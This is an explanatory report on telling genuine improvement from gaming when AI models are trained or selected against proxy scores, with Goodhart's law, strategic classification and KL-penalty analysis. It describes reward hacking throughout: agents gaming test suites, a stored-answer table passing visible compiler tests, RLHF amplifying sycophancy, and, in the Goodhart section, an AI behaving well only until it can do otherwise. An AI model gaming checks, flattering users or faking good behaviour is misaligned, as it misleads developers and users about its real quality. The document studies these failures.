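# Telling gaming from genuine improvement when AI systems are optimized for a score

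## Scores, targets and the ways a model is optimized

AI developers use scores to train models and to choose between them. Each score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a program works or whether an answer helps the person who asked for it. A higher score may therefore mean that the model has more of the capability the developers wanted, or that it has picked up behavior that raises the score without improving the capability. Researchers have developed several tests to distinguish the two.

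A model might be trained to repair software by giving it bug reports, letting it change the project's code, and running a test suite to check each repair. If the pass rate climbs during training, we can't tell from that alone whether the model is fixing more bugs or has found ways to game the tests, such as looking up the fix that the project's programmers later published.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured how large the difference can be. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, trained one model with and without a monitor that checks the record of the model's commands and penalizes shortcuts of this kind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real projects, the unmonitored version passed 77.8% of the time and the monitored version 65.7%. But the monitor flagged more than half of the unmonitored version's successes (41.4 points of the 77.8).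 Excluding flagged attempts, the pass rate was 36.5% for the unmonitored version and 65.0% for the monitored one. These figures probably overstate the monitored version's advantage a little, since it trained against the same monitor that did the counting, and any shortcut the monitor misses counts as clean. The team updated the monitor throughout training to catch new tricks, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

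In this report, the *target* is the quality developers want more of, and the *proxy* is the measurable score they optimize in its place. *Improvement* is a rise in the target caused by optimizing the proxy. *Gaming* is a rise in the proxy without a matching rise in the target, whether or not it is intended. The *base model* is the model before this optimization.

### Four kinds of proxy

A *reward model* learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. In the standard version, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, the numbers r translate into a probability of winning:

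P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. With a two-point lead, it is 88%. Only differences matter, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. Any feature that regularly appeared in the preferred answers can therefore raise the score, including an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

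A *judge* grades outputs directly. It can be a person, but it is usually a language model with written instructions, because that is cheaper. One well-known set of instructions says to ignore the length and order of the answers, which suggests that judges may otherwise be influenced by both. The Qwen Team gave its judge a checklist for web pages, with about 26 items per task. The judge ranked eight models much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual match-ups between models. A judge can therefore rank models well enough and still be unreliable on single outputs, which are what it has to score during training.

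An *automatic check* is a program that checks whether an output passes, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The Qwen Team built its repair tasks from changes that programmers had made to real projects, separating each fix from the tests that came with it. It kept the tests only if they failed on the broken code and passed on the repaired code. This guarantees that the tests distinguish those two versions, but not that they correctly judge other repairs a model might submit. Some tests checked something unrelated to the bug report. Others required the output to contain the original programmer's typing error, so a correct repair would fail.

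A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, often a judge or an automatic check. Developers use benchmarks mostly to compare models and to decide which training changes to keep. Choosing changes this way is also optimization, even if no benchmark question enters the training data. Public scores matter commercially too. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how press releases and company blog posts, which present selected benchmark results, have displaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where people compare models. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 points out that a model that scores 90% on a benchmark for some skill rarely succeeds on 90% of the tasks that require that skill. Benchmark builders favor tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check, and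 these are often a small part of the tasks that require the skill.

The Qwen Team argues that a good proxy would have to be cheap, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, and that existing proxies mostly meet only two of these criteria. Test suites are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user meant. Language-model judges are cheap and closer to the user's meaning, but a model learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert review is faithful and hard to exploit, but it is far too slow and expensive to run on every output.

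### Three ways of optimizing against a proxy

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a chosen set of example outputs, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. The proxy affects training through the choice of examples. Developers can have the model write ten to thirty answers to each prompt, score them all, and fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. The Qwen Team did this for web pages, generating four answers per prompt and scoring them with a judge that operates each page in a live browser. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is reasonable evidence of improvement because the final scores came from people rather than from the judge that filtered the training examples.

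*Reinforcement learning* needs no fixed examples. The model produces an output, the proxy returns a number, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback when the number comes from a reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when it comes from an automatic check. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer that will extract any available increase in reward, whatever its source.

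*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from a model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that best-of-n, like reinforcement learning, can push a proxy past the point where the target stops rising and starts to fall.

Selection can also go badly wrong. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents a specification and a visible set of tests, and held out further tests that combined the same features. One task was to write a C compiler. A search program, a more elaborate version of best-of-n, had the agent produce a series of candidates and favored those that did best on the visible tests. One candidate was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another was a 2,900-line table that recognized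 the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search kept the table, so selection by score was enough to cause the failure without retraining the agent on these tests.

To measure how far optimization has moved a model, researchers use *KL divergence*. It compares the probabilities that the optimized model P and the base model Q give to each possible output y:

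KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

If the optimized model and the base model behave identically, the KL divergence between them is zero. Suppose the base model gives each of two answers half the time, and the optimized model gives the first one 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the KL is about 0.37. It becomes large when the optimized model often produces outputs that the base model almost never would. During reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward to keep the model near its starting point.

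KL measures only how far a model has moved from the base model, so a model that has learned to write better code and one that has learned to pad its code can be equally far from it. The same KL can also reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning moves further in KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization.

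### Strategic classification and Goodhart's law

Scoring rules for people have the same problem, which is studied in a branch of machine learning called *strategic classification*. A decision-maker publishes a rule, and people change their features to pass it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. Formally, the decision-maker publishes a classifier f that returns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x can move to features y at cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth two units more than rejection, so a rejected applicant moves only if c(x, y) is less than two for some accepted y. The decision-maker wants f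 to give the verdict that the applicant's *original* features deserved, so the model treats every change of features as gaming by assumption. It leaves out genuine improvement, such as when parents buy the books and read them with their children.

The general worry is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," groups several different failures together. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) separated four of them, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) analyzed them further.

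*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. The proxy equals the target plus noise, so the top scorers are partly good and partly lucky. In best-of-n sampling, the winning answer tends to be one that the reward model overrates, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a form of the winner's curse. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, then on average half of the winner's lead is noise. The winner is still the best choice, but to find out how good it really is, one should score it again with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's.

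*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and target no longer holds. Lambert's example is a model that repeats rare word fragments because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. People choosing between ordinary answers would rarely have seen such output.

In *causal* Goodhart, a feature accompanies quality without causing it, and someone raises the feature directly. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example, but there is now a fairly good one. When the Qwen Team trained models against a judge that read source code and looked at still screenshots, the models wrote longer and longer styling code and scripts, and the judge's scores went up. An elaborate page presumably needs more code, but adding code does not make a page better. With a judge that operated the page in a browser, output length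 stayed stable and test scores were higher. Garrabrant adds that this failure disappears when one only selects among things that already exist. Picking a finished model by its benchmark score cannot change what the model is able to do, whereas training it on the score can.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. If customers choose models by their place on a public leaderboard, every vendor has a reason to raise its score in whatever way is easiest. Garrabrant's own example is an AI system that does what people want only until it has the power to do otherwise, so its overseers can learn little from its good behavior in training about how it will behave later. The four types often occur together, and a real case may not fit neatly into one.

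### Reward hacking, benchmaxxing and other names

The terms for gaming a score overlap, and their definitions vary. *Reward hacking* is the broadest term in common use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "specification gaming" and "reward overoptimization" among its synonyms and closely related terms, and counts benchmark gaming as one form of it. The paper also cites a stricter definition, which requires the true objective to get worse. Under that definition, a model whose score rises while its quality stays flat has gamed the proxy but has not committed reward hacking. *Specification gaming* emphasizes the task description, which the model follows literally while missing its purpose. Either term would fit the table of stored compiler answers.

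A developer *trains on the test task* by preparing a model with material that resembles a benchmark's tasks. In contamination, by contrast, the benchmark's own questions or close equivalents get into the training data. Lambert notes that the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K come with their own training sets, and that practice on those is very different from learning mathematics in general and then doing well on the benchmark. Such practice may still teach a model something real, so training on the test task is not necessarily gaming. *Benchmaxxing* is a disapproving word for overdoing it. A speaker at AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, explained it as labs "training too hard on benchmarks" and drifting away from what people care about. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, warn that the usual contamination filters miss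 benchmaxxing because they mainly catch copies and near-copies of test questions. If benchmaxxing leaves a model with tricks that work only on the benchmark, it is also reward hacking in the broad sense.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, hold that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not establish hacking, and look instead for solutions that copy values from the tests or return fixed answers. The choice matters because Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs behind their gaps. More often, the agent had built something like a database whose features worked individually but failed in combination, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.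 Hacking is an odd word for that, but it still counts as gaming because the visible score far overstated the software's quality, and gaming does not require intent.

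## Stating what would count as improvement

Whether that database counts as a success depends on what its developers wanted from it. Anyone judging a claimed gain should therefore begin by naming the target, the proxy, the base model, and the optimization whose effect is in question, because changing any one of them can change the verdict. For a model that repairs software, the target might be correct repairs to a certain kind of project, and the proxy might be the pass rate on the projects' test suites. If the optimization is reinforcement learning, the base model is the model before that training.

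### Improvement as a causal effect

The original model of strategic classification can't distinguish improvement from gaming, because it treats every change of features as gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) adds a causal model of how those changes affect the quality the decision-maker cares about. Its running example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this contribute more. This makes them better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled people simply tend to contribute more. Skilled applicants would have more contributions in either case, so the correlation between contributions and skill doesn't show which is true.

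As in the original model, applicants make whichever change maximizes score minus cost. Miller and colleagues treat this response as an *intervention* in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The applicant sets some features to new values. This can alter whatever lies downstream of them, but nothing upstream. The improvement due to the rule f is the average change in the true label Y, which here is engineering skill:

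I(f) = E[Y after the response to f] − E[Y without it]

I(f) is a treatment effect, with exposure to the rule as the treatment. It compares applicants under the rule with the same applicants without it, so a company can't claim improvement just because its rule attracted better people. Miller and colleagues say a rule incentivizes improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

They also prove that reliably designing improving rules requires solving a causal problem. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule when one existed. We could then take two variables known to be directly linked, A and B, and use the procedure to look for a rule that raises B when people can change only A. Assuming that changing a cause can always raise its effect, the procedure would succeed exactly when A causes B. Its result would therefore reveal the direction of causation, which observational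 data generally can't do. This is why a strong correlation between score and target can't rule out causal Goodhart.

### The cheapest route to the score

It's tempting to conclude that a rule produces improvement only if it scores features that cause the target. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with three variables, which we can think of as practice (X), skill (Y) and contributions (Z). Practice causes skill, and skill causes contributions:

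Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise

The rule scores contributions alone, so f = Z. Adding contributions directly does nothing for skill, because the arrow runs the other way. An applicant who raises practice by a₁ and contributions by a₂ pays

cost = ½ (C11·a₁² + 2·C12·a₁·a₂ + C22·a₂²)

A negative C12 means that making both changes together takes less effort than the sum of what each takes alone, perhaps because practice makes contributions quicker to write. When C11·C22 − C12² = 1, the best response is a₁ = −C12 and a₂ = C11. Each unit of practice adds a unit of skill, so I(f) = −C12.

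With C11 = 1, C12 = −0.5 and C22 = 1.25, applicants raise practice by 0.5 and contributions by 1, at a cost of 0.5. Raising contributions by 1 without any practice would cost 0.625. They practice because it lowers the cost of raising their score, and their skill rises by 0.5. With the identity matrix (C11 = C22 = 1 and C12 = 0), they still raise contributions by 1 at a cost of 0.5, but practice would add to that cost, so they skip it and their skill doesn't change. The rule, the causal graph and the rise in the score are the same in both cases, so the difference in skill comes entirely from the costs. If C12 were +0.5 in the first case, practice would make contributing more costly, and the same rule would lower skill by 0.5.

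So to judge a score, we need to know the easiest way to raise it as well as whether it rewards causes or symptoms of the target.

### The definition for a training run

In a training run, the model takes the applicant's place and the score takes the rule's. The response is whatever change the optimization makes to the model. The cost is whatever makes some changes harder to reach than others, including any KL penalty. If T(M) is the average value of the target for model M on a stated set of tasks, then

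improvement = T(model after the optimization) − T(same model without it)

The gain in the proxy is the same difference with the score in place of T. People usually use the base model for the second term, but this can credit the score with changes that the training would have produced anyway. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 by 29.1 points over the base model. Random rewards raised it by 21.4, so rewarding correct answers gained only 7.7 points over the same training with an uninformative reward. The larger figure is right for a claim about the effect of this training on MATH-500 accuracy, and the smaller one for a claim about the effect of rewarding correct answers.

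Nobody has settled why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations: a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies behaviors the model already has, benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data, and the general strength of the starting model. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems, which fits the second explanation. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains from random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked test questions can't fully explain the effect.

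Mao and colleagues also show why a claim of improvement should name the exact base model. They took two snapshots of one model, OLMo-2, from different points in its original training. Both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. The size of a gain therefore depends partly on abilities the base model already has but rarely uses, which its starting score may not reveal.

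The measured improvement also depends on how evaluators prompt the base model. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much models gain from writing out their reasoning before they answer. One commercial model gained 2.7 points on mathematics problems when the baseline prompt asked for only the answer, because the model often wrote out its reasoning anyway. It gained 16.0 points when, in the baseline, the evaluators started its answer for it and cut it off a few words later. Across 29 other models, switching baselines reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. The experiment compared prompts and involved no training, but the same mistake is easy to make when measuring gains from training. If evaluators let the trained model reason at length but hold the base model to a short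 answer, part of the measured gain comes from the difference in instructions.

### Output quality and capability

Some targets are qualities of the output itself, such as whether a web page works or a summary is accurate. Repairing a broken button makes the page better, whether the repair came from real understanding or a lucky guess. A score based on whether the button works therefore measures part of what makes the page good, though it may miss the rest.

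A capability, such as being able to build web pages, causes good outputs, which in turn cause high scores. Optimizing for the score can improve the capability only if improving the capability is the easiest way to raise the score. In the hiring example, likewise, skill rose only when practice made contributions easier. For the C compiler in SpecBench, a table of stored answers was an easier way to raise the score. Whether the target is a capability or the quality of outputs can by itself determine whether a change counts as improvement. Best-of-n sampling, for example, can return better answers, which is an improvement if the target is the quality of the answers, but it can't improve the model's capability because the model stays the same.

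The idea that capabilities cause scores has a precedent in psychological testing. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the results. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that this works for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on the inner workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviors such as addition. Defining reasoning as the behavior itself doesn't help either, because behavior on one test doesn't cause behavior on another. Freiesleben would instead define a capability by its expected relations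 to specific tasks and to other capabilities.

This seems a fair objection to sweeping claims about "reasoning", but we can judge a training run without making such claims. We can define a capability as the success rate over a broad, stated class of tasks. The upstream cause is then whatever change inside the model raises success across that class, and we don't need to find it or give it a psychological name. A stored table of answers fails this standard because it helps only with the programs in the table. Freiesleben's approach also relies on this kind of evidence, since it checks whether performance on different tasks rises and falls together as expected.

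### How much of a gain is improvement

Suppose that training raises a coding model's pass rate from 40% to 60% on a public test suite, the proxy, and from 38% to 50% on a stricter hidden suite. The hidden suite is the *gold measure*, a more trusted measure of the target that nobody optimizes. Finding a good gold measure is a separate problem, so we assume here that this one is sound. The proxy rose by 20 points and the gold measure by 12, which leaves 8 points of the proxy's gain unmatched.

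A yes-or-no verdict loses most of this information. Under Miller and colleagues' definition, this run shows improvement, but so would a run in which the score on the hidden suite rose by a single point. A rule that nobody responds to would count as incentivizing gaming, because it produces no improvement. Averages can also hide differences between tasks, since a model may get better at one kind and worse at another. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for individuals with given features, and the equivalent for a model is to report results by type of task.

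Final scores alone aren't enough either. By the measure Zhao and colleagues use, the invented run ends with a gap of 10 points. But the gap was already 2 points before training, so training added only 8.

Even those 8 points aren't necessarily gaming. Suppose training improves only the model's programming, so that each feature of a program works 60% of the time instead of 40%. If each public test checks one feature, the public pass rate rises 20 points. If each hidden test needs three features to work at once, and they fail independently, the hidden pass rate rises about 15 points, from 6.4% to 21.6%. If genuine improvement in the invented case also raised the hidden score only three-quarters as much as the public one, the 12 hidden points would correspond to 16 public points, leaving 4 unmatched.

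Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, include such an exchange rate in a measure they call the Regret Gap:

Regret Gap = (rise in proxy) − α · (rise in true reward)

α is estimated from the first tenth of training, on the assumption that the proxy and the target still move together then. This makes the measure easy to compute, but α will be wrong if the model starts gaming the proxy during that period.

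Work on strategic classification has also begun to treat improvement as a matter of degree. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) lets a single response be partly gaming and partly improvement. For example, an applicant who does just enough to pass might also raise their chance of being qualified from 30% to 45%. The method doesn't require sorting features into causes and symptoms beforehand, but it assumes that the relation between features and qualification stays the same after people respond. That may be reasonable for coursework or job training, but when someone optimizes a proxy, much of the dispute is about whether that relation still holds. In the hiring example with the identity matrix, this assumption would predict that an extra unit of contributions brings half a unit of skill, when it actually brings none.

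### How the verdict changes with the target

If the stated target of the invented coding run is "passes this public suite", the proxy and the target are the same, so all 20 points are improvement, even if the model memorized the tests. If the target is correct behavior on the cases the hidden suite covers, the gain on that suite matches 12 of the 20 points. If the target is "writes maintainable code", neither suite is much evidence. Experienced programmers would have to review the code, and if they accepted no more of it than before, none of the 20 points would count as improvement.

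Sahoo and Shenk trained a model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward climbed steadily, while accuracy over all 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line where the verdict belonged. A different measure of correctness, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero throughout training, because guessing and never answering both average about zero. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 56% to 66%, but the 66% rests on only about 35 answers, and a smaller test suggested a decrease. The same training therefore made the model much worse, left it about the same, or possibly made it a little better, depending on which measure defines improvement.

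A similar choice lies behind a long-running argument about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Training improved these models if the target is a reliable first answer, but made them worse if the target is the range of problems they can solve at all.

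Later results are mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when applied after fine-tuning. The order of training can't fully explain the mixed results, because Yue and colleagues also started directly from base models in their mathematics experiments and still found the narrowing. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) says the question is still debated. A developer who names the target only after seeing such results can pick whichever number of attempts makes the training look best.

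## How far models of strategic applicants carry over to trained AI systems

The definition of improvement is enough to judge a gain after training. To predict a score's effect before anyone trains on it, we also need an account of how training responds to the score. The applicants in Miller and colleagues' model maximize benefit minus cost. One common form of training has exactly this objective, so some of the reasoning about applicants carries over. But real training runs differ from this form, and the differences can determine whether a model games the score.

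### The KL penalty as a cost

If the KL penalty has weight β, training looks for the distribution of outputs P that maximizes

E_P[r(y)] − β · KL(P ‖ Q)

where Q is the base model and r(y) is the reward for output y. The expected reward corresponds to the applicant's benefit, and distance from the base model corresponds to the cost. For each prompt, the best P is

P*(y) = Q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum therefore reweights the base model's own outputs, and a lower β gives more weight to the high scorers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update on evidence, with the base model as the prior. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For any P, the objective works out to β·log Z − β·KL(P ‖ P*), and since KL is zero for identical distributions and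 positive otherwise, nothing beats P*.

Suppose a base model gives each of two answers half the time, and the first answer scores one point more. With β = 0.455, e^(1/β) is about 9, so the optimum gives the first answer 90% of the time. Moving from 50% to 90% raises the expected reward by 0.4 and the KL penalty by about 0.17. Going on to 95% would add 0.05 to the reward but 0.058 to the penalty.

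The target Y changes as well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that it changes by Cov(Y, e^(r/β)) / Z, where Cov is the covariance over the base model's outputs. When β is large, and the push therefore weak, this is approximately

change in Y ≈ Cov(r, Y) / β

So a weak push raises the target if the better outputs already tend to score higher. It doesn't matter why they score higher.

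Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each question in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the covariance predicts. When optimization is strong, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

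Whether weakly optimizing for a feature improves quality depends on how the feature and quality covary among answers to the same prompt. Suppose longer answers are better only because hard questions call for both more length and more care. Length and quality then correlate across prompts, but longer answers to the same prompt are no better, so weakly optimizing for length doesn't improve quality.

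We can also derive the quadratic cost from the hiring example. Assume that, for a given prompt, the features of the base model's answers follow a joint bell curve with covariance matrix Σ. Assume also that the reward is a weighted sum w·x of those features, and that training reaches P*. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(w·x/β) moves its center without changing its shape, so training shifts the average features by some vector a. The KL divergence of this shift is ½ aᵀΣ⁻¹a, so training maximizes

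w·a − ½ aᵀ(βΣ⁻¹)a

and the best shift is a = Σw/β. The matrix βΣ⁻¹ stands exactly where the applicant's cost matrix C stood. A feature that varies a lot among the base model's answers is cheap to change, and one that hardly varies is expensive. If two features tend to rise together, raising both is cheaper than raising one alone, which is what a negative C12 meant for practice and contributions.

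In models of strategic applicants, someone has to guess how hard each feature is for applicants to change. For a trained AI system, developers could estimate this by sampling from the base model, as long as the assumptions behind the estimate roughly hold. The distributions of real features are often far from bell curves, and the reward may depend on the features in complicated ways, so I would trust the direction of such an estimate more than its size.

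### An example with answer length

Suppose the length of an answer is the sum of information and padding, which vary independently, each with variance 1. The reward is length, and the target is information. Training raises length by Var(length)/β, which is 2/β, and information by Cov(length, information)/β, which is 1/β, so half of the added length is information.

If padding has variance 9 instead, length rises by 10/β and information still rises by 1/β, so only a tenth of the added length is information. The greater variance also increases the KL divergence, which at β = 1 is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. If developers stop both runs at a KL divergence of 1, information rises by 1 in the first case and by about 0.45 in the second.

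So far, padding has only wasted optimization. Suppose instead that each unit of padding lowers quality by half as much as a unit of information raises it. Optimizing for length then raises quality by 0.5/β when padding has variance 1 and lowers it by 3.5/β when padding has variance 9. The reward and the causal relation between information, padding and length are the same in both cases.

Someone who pads finished answers can raise the reward as far as they like without adding any information.

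### Selection and intervention

We can use this to check the claim in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that causal Goodhart disappears when one samples cases with a high proxy value instead of raising the proxy directly. Suppose we draw 16 answers and keep the longest. On average, its length is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If padding has variance 1, the longest answer is 2.5 units longer than average and has 1.25 more units of information. If padding has variance 9, it is 5.6 units longer but has only 0.56 more units of information.

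The claim holds up, since selection brings in some information in both cases and adding padding brings in none. But the result of selection can be almost as bad. If padding varied enough, it would make up nearly all the extra length even under pure selection. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as ignoring an additional cause of the metric. Selecting on such a metric leads to a worse case of regressional Goodhart, or sometimes extremal Goodhart, but not causal Goodhart.

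Garrabrant's 2017 remark that he knew of no good AI example makes sense for choosing between finished algorithms, his illustration of a safe procedure. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggested an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In their example, informative answers are both longer and better, so the reward model learns to favor length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. They expected this to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

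For best-of-n, I think they are right about how it would look but wrong that the answers would be no better. Their formula for regressional Goodhart divides the gain between the target and the noise in proportion to their variances, which gives the same half and tenth as above. By that formula, information rises in proportion to the reward, so the longer answers do contain more of it. The answers would be no better if length and information went together in the reward model's training data but not in the base model's answers, or if the optimizer could lengthen answers regardless of content. In either case, the reward would rise while the information stayed flat.

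Whether gradient training acts like selection or like intervention depends on how far it goes and on what the network can easily learn. *Policy gradient*, the standard update in reinforcement learning, makes outputs that score above the model's current average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares it with fine-tuning on a model's own successful outputs, which is selection. With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy-gradient step on fresh outputs points in the same direction as the first step of this fine-tuning. A single small step of reinforcement learning is therefore close to selection from what the model already does.

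Over many steps, the share of each gain in length that is information can fall, because each step selects from the outputs of the latest model. In the idealized example, the variances stay fixed, so half of each gain is always information. But a real question has a limited amount worth saying in answer. Once most answers already say it, the variance of information might fall to 0.1 while the variance of padding stays at 1, and then only one-eleventh of the next gain is information. By the end, training may have had much the same effect as adding padding by hand.

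A network also doesn't store a separate probability for every answer, so an update that makes one long answer more likely changes the probabilities of many others. The easiest change may be a general habit, such as ending with a summary. The model then adds summaries to thin answers as readily as to informative ones. Pure reweighting can't have this effect because it leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs unchanged. If answers of the same length get the same reward, then under reweighting they contain as much information on average as they did before training.

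That suggests comparing the trained model's answers with base-model answers that got the same score on the same prompts. If the trained model's answers are worse, training has done more than select among the base model's answers. This comparison works only at scores the base model reaches reasonably often, which leaves out the most heavily optimized outputs.

### Where the comparison with applicants fails

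The formal match ends when there is no KL penalty, because setting β to zero leaves an objective that makes no reference to the base model (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Even then, reinforcement learning often keeps the model close to where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that when a new task has several solutions, reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh outputs tends toward the one closest in KL to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's tendency to preserve old abilities to its use of fresh outputs rather than to the KL term. Fine-tuning on outputs refreshed on every pass through the data had much of the same effect, while fine-tuning on outputs from the starting model alone did not. Staying close to the base model does not favor improvement in particular, since padding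 is the nearby solution if the base model already pads a lot.

Applicants also have preferences before the rule exists. They want the job, and they weigh making contributions against having free time. Training can push a model toward a high score whether or not the model wants one. This matters in practice because a model trained to pad keeps padding after the developers switch off the reward model, whereas an applicant has no reason to keep buying unread books once the school stops counting them.

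Training usually stops short of the optimum, too. Miller and colleagues' result that designing rules that encourage improvement requires causal knowledge holds even if people get only a fixed fraction of the best achievable benefit minus cost. Predictions about a particular score depend more on how close training gets to the optimum. If memorizing tests gets a coding model 95% of the achievable reward and learning to program gets it all, a training run that comes within 10% of the maximum could produce either behavior.

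It isn't clear what corresponds to the applicant when an AI system is trained. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A model with fixed weights doesn't adapt when developers change the reward, unless information about the change reaches it, for instance through its prompt. The training process does adapt, because a different reward would have produced a different model. The developers also adapt. They decide which runs to continue and which results to publish, and they interact strategically with benchmark designers.

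We can judge whether a gain is genuine without knowing who or what corresponds to the strategic applicant, such as the training process or the developer. We do need to know this to prevent gaming, because each faces different obstacles. A KL penalty makes it harder for training to move toward a strange exploit, but it doesn't make it harder for a developer to choose a flattering benchmark.

### What training finds and learns first

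An applicant can hear about a trick and use it the next day, but reinforcement learning can favor an exploit only after the model has produced it. Suppose an exploit scores one point more than anything else and the base model produces it once in a million outputs. At β = 0.05, the formula for P* multiplies the exploit's odds by about 485 million, so the ideal optimizer would produce it 99.8% of the time. But if a training run draws 10,000 outputs from the base model, there is about a 1% chance that any of them contains the exploit.

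A rare exploit can have little effect on training even when sampling doesn't miss it by chance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that updates on every possible output at once, each in proportion to its probability. The paper proves that wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect the result. However, the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so a rare exploit may do nothing in a short run and still take over in a long one.

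Fine-tuning on successes is even more conservative. Russo shows that it solves its own benefit-and-cost problem, with a different measure of distance that heavily penalizes moving probability to rare outputs. When the distance is capped, the highest probability that an output with initial probability δ can reach scales with √δ under this measure and with 1/log(1/δ) under KL. For δ of one in a million, these are 0.001 and about 0.07, ignoring constant factors.

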